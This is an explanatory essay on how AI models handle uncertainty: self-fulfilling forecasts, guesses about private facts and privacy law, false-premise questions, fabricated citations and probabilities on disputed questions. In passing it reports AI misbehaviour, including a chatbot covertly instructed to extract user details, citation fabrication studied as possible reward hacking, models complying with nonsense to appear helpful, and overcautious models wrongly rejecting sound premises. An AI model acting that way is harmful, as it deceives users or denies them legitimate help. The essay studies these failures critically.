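Imagine a bank with a 4% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing one frightens depositors, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the real risk. If the published forecast is *p*, the real risk is 4% + 0.6p. A model that says 4% will be wrong, because its forecast raises the risk to 6.4%. The only forecast that matches the real risk is 10%:

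4% + 0.6 × 10% = 10%.

A model that gave many such banks a 10% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would have more than doubled the number of failures. A Brier score compares forecasts only with actual outcomes, so it doesn't measure how many of those failures the forecasts caused.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Suppose an epidemic has a 60% chance of reaching a city if nobody is warned, and each percentage point in the forecast leads people to take precautions that cut the risk by half a point. A forecast of 60% would reduce the real risk to 30% and look like a false alarm. A forecast of 40% would be accurate, because the risk would fall to 40%, but it would leave the city in more danger than the forecast of 60%.

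In both examples, the model could state the assumption behind its estimate: "If depositors stay calm, the chance is about 4%." This is a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if something else does. Such forecasts are especially useful when the outcome depends on the user's own decision, but they are easy to misread. Alexander gives the example of whether a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy was already helping them win. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to use Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, to test whether AI forecasters can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome changes, which they can't do with an election.

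## Should a model estimate private facts about people and organisations?

Unlike the result of the next election, a private fact is already known to someone. Somebody at Acme, for example, knows why the company wants XYZ. Asking that person may work better than any estimate, but they may have good reasons for keeping quiet and are often not part of the conversation. It therefore matters whether the fact is about the user, another person or an organization.

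### Facts about the user

When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, only the user knows whether they mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. OpenAI (2025) says the model should assume New York, state that assumption and invite a correction. If the user asks who is on the roster of "the Giants", a name shared by at least three sports teams, the model should ask which team they mean or cover them all, unless it already knows which one the user supports.

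In both examples, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Suppose the model would guess the right Rochester 80% of the time, a wrong guess wastes 20 seconds, and answering a question takes the user 5 seconds. Guessing wastes 0.2 × 20 = 4 seconds on average, which is slightly better than asking. OpenAI's example of a serious mistake is sending an ex a text message meant for the user's spouse. Even a 1% chance of that would justify a question.

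Declining is rarely the best response when the user can supply the missing fact. If a user sends a photo of a pill bottle with an unreadable label and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI counts both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen as violations.

Users don't know everything about themselves. Someone who asks "Am I depressed?" wants an estimate and has the most to gain from a good one. The model can ask about symptoms, say how well they fit depression, and suggest seeing a doctor who can check.

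A model takes a greater risk when it acts on its own prediction of what the user wants. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning from the October 2026 version that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

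### Why does Acme want XYZ?

The October 2025 *Model Spec* considers three replies to the Acme question. It rejects one that states a motive as fact and another that says only that the reason is "hard to say" and "all just speculation at this point". It approves the third, which describes the motives suggested in news reports, adds others that Acme might have, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything.

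The second reply is true, but OpenAI says it conflicts with the chain of command, the document's rules about whose instructions a model should follow. The user asked for an explanation, and the model didn't share useful material it had. The approved reply includes that material and distinguishes what comes from reports from what the model suggests itself.

If there are no reports to cite, the model should instead present the possible motives as its own guesses, because an invented news story would mislead the user more than either of the rejected replies.

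A model could also go further than the approved reply by saying which motive the evidence supports best. If it gives probabilities, they don't have to add up to 100%, because a company can have several motives at once. For example, there could be a 60% chance that Acme wants XYZ's patents and a 50% chance that it wants to remove a competitor. The user may learn more from the companies' own documents than from any of these guesses. When a listed American company agrees to a merger, the papers sent to its shareholders normally give the board's reasons, though perhaps not all of them.

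OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* several times since October 2025. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions do not mention the Acme example. The larger revision of October 29, 2026 reorganized the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so the example may have been changed or removed. The principle probably remains, since Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one "philosophically and practically".

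Guesses about organizations can do damage too. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it. But companies have no health or family life to protect, and investors, employees and voters have good reasons to ask what they are doing. Guesses about a named person's motives are different. "Acme may want XYZ's patents" is about a company, while "Acme's chief executive may be buying XYZ to hide his gambling debts" is about somebody's private life.

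### What models can infer about strangers

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that models' guesses about people were already much better than chance, and so could threaten privacy. In one example, someone wrote about getting stuck on their commute waiting for a "hook turn". The writer never named a city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly inferred Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn.

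The researchers collected 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016, from 520 public Reddit profiles. They read the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Then they had nine models guess the same attributes from the comments. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three. The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as using human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

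The "correct" answers were the researchers' own conclusions, which the Reddit users never confirmed, so the 85% measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader. The human readers had some advantages over the model, since they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases.

The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Even so, they recorded only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes (520 × 8), or 28%. About three-quarters of those were in the two easiest of five difficulty levels, and the most common attribute was sex, which a random guess would get right about half the time. The experiment shows that models can find clues when a person can find them too, but not that a model would be right 85% of the time about a randomly chosen stranger or would recognize when there were no clues. The eight attributes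 did not include illness or sexual orientation.

Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial anonymization software to remove names and places, but models could still infer many attributes from local slang and context. In a simulated experiment, a chatbot with a hidden instruction to learn about its user drew out personal details with harmless-looking questions.

Newer models can do more. In 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 found that it could often work out where a photograph had been taken, even without an obvious landmark. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether models could link accounts belonging to the same person. In their best result, the system found about two-thirds of the true matches, and about 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy.

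This makes inferences about anonymous accounts more dangerous. A guess that an unnamed Reddit user is ill does little harm until someone attaches a name to it. If a system proposes 1,000 matches between accounts and names with 90% accuracy, about 100 of them will attach the guess to the wrong person.

### Why calibration does not remove the harm

Unlike the cake seller's rain forecast, an estimate of a private fact can hurt people even when it is calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% chance that each of 1,000 named people is gay. About 700 of them are, and the model has exposed something that many may have hidden from their families, their employers or, in some countries, the police. The other 300 are not gay but may be treated as if they were.

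Call the average harm *a* for people about whom the guess is right and *b* for people about whom it is wrong. The average harm over the whole group is

0.7a + 0.3b.

Calibration ensures that 0.7 and 0.3 are the right weights, but it doesn't reduce the harms, *a* and *b*. If the two harms are equal, the probability doesn't affect the expected harm, since 0.7*a* + 0.3*a* = *a*.

Better discrimination, meaning a forecaster's ability to tell cases apart, can increase the harm to the people being assessed. An employer might secretly reject any applicant with more than a 20% chance of serious illness. In the cost-loss model, a forecaster who can tell sick applicants from healthy ones is valuable to this employer. But the better the forecaster is, the more reliably the employer rejects sick applicants. The cost-loss model counts only the costs to the person who receives the forecast, which is reasonable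 for rain forecasts but leaves out the harm to applicants here.

A low estimate can also do harm. If a model gives a 5% chance that a named teacher has abused a pupil, few parents will feel reassured. Most will wonder what evidence the estimate is based on, though there may be none.

Declining has a problem of its own, because the pattern of refusals can reveal a guess. If a model cheerfully says "I've seen no sign of it" about most people and "I can't discuss that" about a few, the refusals identify the few. The *Model Spec* deals with the same problem for confidential instructions. When a user asks whether such instructions contain a certain word, the model should refuse whether or not they do, so that the refusal gives nothing away. A model that won't guess at people's sexuality should likewise decline for everybody, however strong or weak the evidence. (If someone has spoken publicly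 about being gay, the model can report that, because it isn't guessing.)

### False claims and the law

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never been accused of any crime. The reply also contained true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made it more convincing to a neighbor.

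The chatbot in this case stated an invention as fact, so the case is not evidence about careful estimates. But it does show how a wrong claim can harm a private person. Adding a probability would hardly have helped, since nobody would want a chatbot to tell their neighbors that they had "perhaps a 10% chance" of being a murderer. OpenAI lists damaging errors about a person, spread further by social media, among the risks of its models.

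The complaint relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In 2017, the EU's highest court held in the *Nowak* case that personal data can include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. A model's guess about a named person can therefore be personal data.

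Two of the GDPR's rules correspond roughly to the two harms in the formula. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and organizations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is not. Article 9 restricts the use of data about health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects, even when the data is correct. Organizations generally need explicit consent or one of a short list of other justifications to use such data.

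In 2022, the same court applied Article 9 to inferences. Lithuania required some people who worked with public money to declare their interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Because a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, the court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data. A model that infers someone's orientation from their posts does something similar, though with less certainty.

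It is less clear when an estimate counts as inaccurate. Britain's data protection regulator, which applies very similar rules, says in its guidance that an opinion isn't necessarily inaccurate just because it later proves wrong, provided the record makes clear that it is an opinion. Stating uncertainty may therefore help a company comply with Article 5, but it does not exempt the company from Article 9.

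A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes probably doesn't satisfy the accuracy rule in European data protection law. A task force of European data protection authorities said in 2024 that such warnings were useful but not sufficient. An American court gave them more weight in 2025, after a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The task force and the court were considering different laws, and the host would have had a stronger case if the journalist had published the story.

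Errors can also be hard to correct. In an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it.

### "People make these guesses every day"

People constantly guess what others are thinking, and would get on badly if they didn't. If you tell a friend that your boss has gone quiet, the friend will say that your boss is probably just busy. It would be odd for a model to refuse to make the same kind of guess.

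Most everyday guesses about other people carry little risk, and a model should make them. If a user asks why their boss has gone silent, the model can offer several explanations, say which seems most likely, and suggest asking her. The boss loses nothing, and the user may worry less. Only the user sees the guess, and they know the boss and can judge whether it makes sense.

The comparison does not hold for sensitive facts about people the user could identify. A friend who speculates about a neighbor's health does it once and still has to deal with the neighbor afterwards. A model can make the same kind of guess about thousands of strangers, at the low cost that Staab and colleagues measured. The GDPR reflects part of this difference. It exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities, but not the companies that provide the tools they use.

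The *Model Spec* is cautious even about relationships. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The approved reply states that the model can't predict how she will respond, and offers general advice on rebuilding trust. OpenAI rejects "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a white lie. The approved reply seems right not to give a number, because the model has only one sentence about the couple, while the user knows her well. But it could add, without pretending to know her mind, that confessing fully and early tends to go better than being found out. He can also ask her, though she may not know yet.

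Asking the person directly isn't always safe, as when a user wants to know whether a violent partner is likely to attack them again. Professionals who support abuse victims assess that risk from warning signs, such as whether the partner has tried to strangle the victim before or has access to a gun. A model should help the user go through those signs and find support, even though this produces an unflattering estimate about someone who hasn't agreed to it. The user has a great deal to lose without the estimate, and the partner's wish for privacy is a poor reason to withhold it. Similarly, a model can discuss whether a user's elderly mother might have dementia, since the user is trying to get her care.

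### When group statistics are enough

Many questions that seem to require a guess about individuals don't. Suppose a caterer has 200 wedding guests and knows that about 6% of people in the area are vegetarian. That means about 12 vegetarian meals, and 18 would almost always be enough if the guests are typical. The caterer doesn't need to work out from anyone's social media posts whether they eat meat. (Putting the question on the invitation would be better still.)

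A manager who asks whether someone on the team is hiding a mental illness may want to know how to run a workplace where some people have one. The model can give information on how common such illnesses are and what helps, without discussing any particular person.

A group statistic is no longer harmless when someone applies it to a named person. "About 6% of people here are vegetarian" describes an area, but "there's a 30% chance that Tom has depression, because that is the rate in his profession" is a guess about Tom, and a poor one if the model knows nothing else about him. Even a good statistic may be unnecessary. Most nurses are women, so a model would usually be right to assume that a user's nurse is a woman. OpenAI still tells its models to write "ask your nurse" instead of "ask her", because the advice is just as useful without the guess.

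## What should a model say about something that does not exist?

The question of whether Tom has depression has an answer, even if nobody should guess it, but some questions have no answer because they assume something false. Suppose a user asks "What year did she win the prize?" about a chemist who never won it. Replying "I don't know" suggests that there is a year and that somebody else could supply it. Replying "Probably 1998, with 60% confidence" is worse because it adds a false date, and either reply leaves the user still believing that she won.

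Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, illustrates the difference with a photograph of a picnic. If someone asks whether a woman in the picture has perfect pitch, the best reply is that it's impossible to tell. If someone asks what color the horse is and there is no horse, the best reply is to say so and, ideally, to clear up the confusion, as in "Those aren't boots, they're black sandals."

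Hedging an answer doesn't help if the answer still accepts a false premise. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked models in German whether voters resented that the far-right AfD party did not favor permanent border controls between EU countries. The AfD did favor them. Meta's Llama 3 replied that it was hard to say exactly what voters thought, but that many seemed angry about the party's position, and it expressed no doubt about the premise.

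Philosophers disagree about whether such a question has only false answers or no answer. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present King of France is bald" is false because part of its meaning is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker who says this takes the king's existence for granted rather than asserting it, so without a king the sentence is neither true nor false. A bet that the nonexistent chemist won in 1998 would lose on Russell's view, but on Strawson's it would be more natural to call off the bet and return the money.

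On both views, no year is correct, so a model shouldn't give probabilities for different years that add up to 100%. If it gives a 30% chance that she won at all, its probabilities for the years should add up to 30%, with the other 70% assigned to "she never won". It can still say "If she did win, it was probably in the late 1990s", provided it mentions the doubt first.

A correction such as "She never won it" is an answer, and often the most useful one available. Researchers often count corrections as a kind of abstention, however. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists refuting the question alongside saying "I don't know".

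### What exactly is missing?

Many false-premise questions assume a false connection between real things, such as "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" Martin Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789, and Curie discovered polonium and radium, so a good reply can correct the mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. Similarly, Sambara, Pu and colleagues write in *MedRedFlag* that safe medical communication should address the patient's misconception first, then the situation that led to the question.

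An invented name may have no correct version for a model to offer. "Entermolecule chemistry" sounds like a branch of science, but researchers made it up by joining parts of real words. If a name looks like a typing error, the model can suggest a similar real term, but it should say that it is substituting one term for another. If it explains the real term without saying so, the user will think the invented one is real.

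A missing record is harder to spot, because a citation to an invented court case looks just like a citation to a real one. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes.

In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis asks for the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, a detective in the Sherlock Holmes stories. It isn't given in the stories, and there is nothing beyond them to investigate, so a model that says this has answered the question completely. An estimate of nearly 50% for type O would describe the British population, not Lestrade. Some unstated details can be worked out, though. Lewis notes that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington station than to Waterloo, which follows from his address and a map of London.

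### How likely is it that the study exists?

A study that doesn't exist has no findings to estimate, but a model can estimate whether the study exists, since that question has a definite answer.

Suppose a user asks about a study that the model doesn't recognize, and the model initially puts the chance that it is real at 50%. The model then runs a search that finds 90% of real studies and never returns a match for a fake one. Out of 200 such studies, 100 would be real, and the search would find 90 of them. Of the 110 it wouldn't find, 10 would be real. So if the search finds nothing, the chance that the study exists is 10/110, or about 9%.

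In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *s* is the share of real studies that the search finds, the chance that a study exists after a failed search is

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

The table gives the result for three starting points. A starting point of 10% might suit a reference that came from a chatbot, and 90% might suit one that the user copied from a textbook.

| Share of real studies the search finds | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
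|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |

If a search misses most of the studies that exist, finding nothing should barely lower the model's confidence that a particular study exists. For example, if the search finds only one in five existing studies, a failed search lowers a 50% probability to 44%, so "I couldn't find it, so it doesn't exist" would be a serious overstatement. Repeating the search in the same database adds little, because it will probably miss the same studies again.

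The right value of *s* also depends on what the model is looking for. A search that finds nearly every famous paper may miss half of the papers in small regional journals. An official list of prizewinners, by contrast, is complete, so if the chemist is not on it, the model can say that she didn't win.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a language model with web search to check whether citations were real. Partway through the study, the searches became less reliable and the checker began failing to confirm works that existed. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

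Even a very large search can miss terms that exist. Jung and Gonen built *PhantomBench* (2026), a test, from 62,411 invented terms and names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they rechecked some of them with a web search, it flagged 4.6% as existing.

Finding a study in a search doesn't always prove that it exists, because invented references now appear in published papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three leading conferences on language technology, which found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. If a search turns up 10% of fake studies because other papers cite them, a model that was 50% sure a study exists should be about 90% sure after a hit. The model should look for the study itself, not just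 a mention of it.

A good reply would say where the model looked and how much the search proves: "I couldn't find this study in two large databases. They cover most medical journals, so I'd put the chance that it exists at about 10%. Do you have a link?"

### Tests with invented names and nonsense

Researchers were testing how models handle questions with false premises before most people had used a chatbot. One dataset, FalseQA (2023), contained 2,365 such questions, including "How many eyes does the sun have?" The paper found that language models already had the knowledge to reject these questions and could learn to do so from about 256 examples. Another dataset, (QA)² (2023), used questions that people had typed into search engines, including the one about Curie and uranium. The models of the time struggled with them.

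Newer models still treat invented terms as real, and how often they do so depends heavily on the wording of the question. Jung and Gonen asked about the same invented terms in several ways. The table shows how often some of the models treated a term as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
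| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four questions, and the large version of Llama 3 explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the small one. These models had no web search, which Jung and Gonen say often helps commercial chatbots recognize that a term doesn't exist.

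Jung and Gonen hand-checked 64 replies that counted as declining and found false information in 17% of them. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", one model said the crash wasn't widely known, then described a different one in detail.

BullshitBench tests whether models reject nonsensical questions that use real technical vocabulary. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for 100 such questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 48% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The weakest models rejected 2%. The results predate the GPT-6 models, but such a large gap between models of the same generation suggests that training makes a big difference.

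Medical questions can be harder because the false premise is often only one detail of a long story. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested models on questions that a cancer patient might ask, each containing a false assumption. A language model wrote the questions and cancer specialists checked them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each corrected the false assumption in at most 43% of the 585 questions, according to Paper Notes, a site that summarizes research.

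### Fabricated citations

In a 2023 study described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were made up. Many of the fake references combined a real author's name with a made-up title, so looking up the author would not have exposed them.

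Models still produce false citations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of citations were false, depending on the model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because studies cover different topics and differ on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as false.

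Asking a model for its sources can make it fabricate more. Naboulsi tested openly available models on 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before this training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained assistants, but not in the raw models overall. The increase was 28 points larger than the one from asking for an equally long answer without citations, so length alone doesn't explain it.

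Naboulsi suggests that training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, but acknowledges that the models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Either way, a list of references is poor evidence that a model has checked anything. The models in this experiment were much smaller than the best commercial ones, so the rates may not apply to those.

### Do models miss the problem or go along with it?

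A model might explain an invented term because it mistakes it for a real one, or because the user seems to want an explanation. The PhantomBench results suggest that the second reason matters. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 42% of them when asked what they meant. Part of that gap may come from the wording, though, since asking "Does this term actually exist?" suggests that it might not. Models that were better at rejecting invented terms also tended to decline more often when asked about real ones.

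Clearer evidence comes from medicine. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that complied with illogical requests even though they had enough information to reject them. In one test, researchers asked models for a note telling people to avoid Tylenol and take acetaminophen instead, though the two are the same drug.

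Models sometimes point out a problem with a question and then answer it anyway. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a pseudonymous critique of the benchmark, found that about 6% of the replies scored as accepting nonsense explicitly recognized the problem. When asked about "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that this was not a standard legal term, and then built a scoring system for it. The critique argues that the benchmark confuses failing to notice nonsense with choosing to be helpful. That is true, but a user who receives a scoring system will probably use it despite the caveat.

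In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests that assumed, with varying strength, that the claim was true. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim. The researchers then read the models' reasoning in 240 cases where two models had supported a false claim. The models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning in 57% of these cases and selected or distorted the evidence in 43%. They made things up in about 12%, nearly always when asked to write something.

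With subtler mistakes, models often do seem to miss the problem. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small models on real questions from Reddit, some with false premises. Using the models' confidence in their answers to pick the false-premise question from a pair, where the other question was sound, would have worked 49% to 58% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A detector trained on the models' internal activity was right 69% to 73% of the time. The models therefore contained some information about the false premises that didn't affect their confidence, but not enough for the detector to catch false premises reliably.

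So models probably go along with many obviously made-up things and miss many subtle errors. They need permission, or training, to contradict the user in the first case and better information in the second.

### Denying things that are real

Telling a model to be more suspicious can make it challenge questions that have nothing wrong with them. When Wagner instructed a model to check the premises of each question, it wrongly challenged 57% of the sound ones. Using the internal detector to decide when to give that instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

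In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that, across four sets of questions, methods that caught more false premises usually rejected more true ones too. They also read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found that only about 13 had a false premise, a much smaller share than in most tests.

That low base rate makes false alarms a serious problem. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of false premises and 23.7% of true ones. If 13% of premises are false, then out of 1,000 questions it would make

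- 130 × 0.937 ≈ 122 justified challenges
- 870 × 0.237 ≈ 206 mistaken ones.

Nearly two-thirds of the model's corrections would be wrong. A model that behaved this way would do well on a test made up entirely of false premises, but it would quickly annoy its users.

The risk of wrongly rejecting something real is higher for obscure things. Jung and Gonen found that models that declined more often on invented terms also tended to decline more often on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with only 0.31 for common terms. A model that correctly rejects an invented disease may therefore also tell a person with a rare disease that it doesn't exist.

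A model can also deny that something real is true because it is recent. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that Gemini 3, with its search tool turned off, denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it.

The formula for the missing study explains what went wrong. A model without a search tool can check only its memory, which, like a search, finds some real things and misses others. It might recall nearly every major battle of the Second World War, so an unfamiliar one is probably invented. But it can't recall anything that happened after its training data ended, so *s* is 0 for those events, and failing to recall one doesn't change the probability that it happened. If about 87% of users' premises are sound, that probability should start high. The model should search if it can, and otherwise say that the event may be too recent for it to know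 about.

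## Can a model put a probability on a question that is disputed or may never be settled?

A model can search for what happened after its training data ended, but no search will settle how Covid-19 began or whether euthanasia should be legal. The dispute over Covid-19 is about what happened. It is less clear that a probability can help people who argue about euthanasia, because they disagree mostly about what is right.

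### Facts, values and mixtures

The question of how the virus that causes Covid-19 first reached people has a definite answer, even if nobody ever finds it. In January 2025, the CIA judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. That June, an advisory group of the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favored an animal origin, though it lacked data it had requested from China. A probability would express such judgments more precisely than "more likely", which covers everything from 51% to 99%. A government might spend much more on laboratory safety if the probability of a research-related origin were 99% than if it were 51%.

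The model has to define the explanations before it gives them probabilities. If a researcher caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave, the origin was both natural and research-related. A model that gives a probability for "a lab leak" should say whether it counts that case.

A good test for a dispute about values is whether it would continue if both sides agreed on all the facts. Two people could agree on how many patients would ask for euthanasia, how often doctors would misjudge a case and how often relatives would apply pressure. One could still believe that adults may choose their own death, and the other that doctors must never kill.

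Most political questions mix the two. Take "Should the US government have ordered everyone to wear masks in 2020?" One part is factual: how many deaths would the order have prevented? The other part is a matter of value: how many prevented deaths would justify such an order? Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that the order would have prevented almost no deaths, a 60% chance of about 10,000 and a 20% chance of about 50,000. The average is

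0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 50,000 = 16,000.

Someone who thinks preventing 5,000 deaths would justify the order should support it, and someone who would require 100,000 should oppose it. Both can use the same estimate, just as stallholders facing different canopy prices could use the same rain forecast.

Splitting a question this way doesn't make the model neutral, because somebody has to choose which facts to estimate. A model that estimates deaths but ignores the burden on deaf people who read lips favors one side. The model can reduce this problem by asking which consequences the user cares about.

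### Does a probability fit a moral claim?

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to say "There is a 65% chance that euthanasia should be legal." Moral realists believe that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. On that view, people can be 65% sure of a moral claim just as they can be 65% sure of a historical one, and they can use that number when deciding how to act. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong might stop eating it to be safe.

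Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, roughly as a cheer or a boo does, and a boo can't be 65% likely to be true. But people feel surer of some moral views than of others, and expressivists need to explain this. They could say that confidence is the strength of the attitude. The philosopher Michael Smith objected in 2002 that the strength of one attitude can't represent both confidence and importance, because the two are separate. You can be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, and unsure whether abortion is wrong while believing that it would be very serious if it were.

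In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and about 26% toward its denial, so a model shouldn't assume that either side is right. The betting view of probability doesn't resolve the matter, since nobody could settle a bet about euthanasia. But that isn't enough to rule out giving a probability, because nobody could settle a bet about Aristotle's dinner conversation either, and that question plainly has an answer.

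Even if the realists are right, "65%" would be a poor reply to someone asking about euthanasia. It gives no reasons, and the number might only reflect which opinions were common in the model's training text. The model can help more with related factual questions, such as what happened in countries that legalized euthanasia. It can also reason from the user's values: "If you think patients may refuse treatment that keeps them alive, you need a reason to treat assisted dying differently."

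### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to answer most moral questions by describing the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it also tells them not to pretend that all moral answers are equally valid, and to say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

The *Model Spec* also has a rule that no topic is off limits, provided the reply respects its safety rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule as a guideline, the level that is easiest to override, so a company that builds a homework helper can stop it from discussing elections.

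In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when its conclusion conflicts with the position of an official body. They treat deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, and they reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". On contested political subjects, they want Claude to give balanced information and, by default, to keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

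Both companies are more cautious about a model's opinions than about its estimates. Neither document seems to rule out a well-supported probability about Covid-19's origin, because that is an estimate, even though the subject is politically charged.

### The case for saying less

A newspaper columnist who gives a 70% chance that the virus leaked from a laboratory reaches some readers, and rival columnists reply. A popular model gives much the same answer to everyone who asks, so its mistakes don't cancel out as some of the columnists' mistakes do. OpenAI describes its systems as serving hundreds of millions of users. If 300 million people asked about the virus and 2% changed their minds, 6 million people would move in the same direction. A model's number may also sound like the result of a calculation even when it comes from whichever side wrote more of the training text.

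However, declining to answer affects the same 300 million people. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's line that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." If the evidence favors one explanation by four to one, answering "experts disagree" will leave many people thinking that the odds are even. Others will go to a partisan source that admits no doubt.

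The worry about influence is strongest when the model gives only a number. If it also lists the main evidence on each side and the discoveries that would change its estimate, users can disagree with it for a reason. Declining to take sides does less harm on a question of pure value, where it hides no evidence, as long as the model still explains the arguments. But the case for giving a factual estimate depends on the estimate being good, and nobody can check it against an outcome.

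### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Suppose a model tells one user there is a 70% chance that the virus reached people without research being involved, and tells another there is a 45% chance that research was involved. Exactly one of these explanations must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, and we can see that they don't without knowing anything about viruses. A model betting at those odds would spend $1.15 on two tickets that together always pay $1, losing 15 cents. Bettors call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

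In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure a model's inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar of bets, that someone could make by betting against it. In the example, the profit is 15 cents on two $1 tickets, or 7.5 cents per dollar. The same figure gives the smallest correction that removes the contradiction, since lowering both probabilities by 7.5 points, to 62.5% and 37.5%, makes them add up to 100%.

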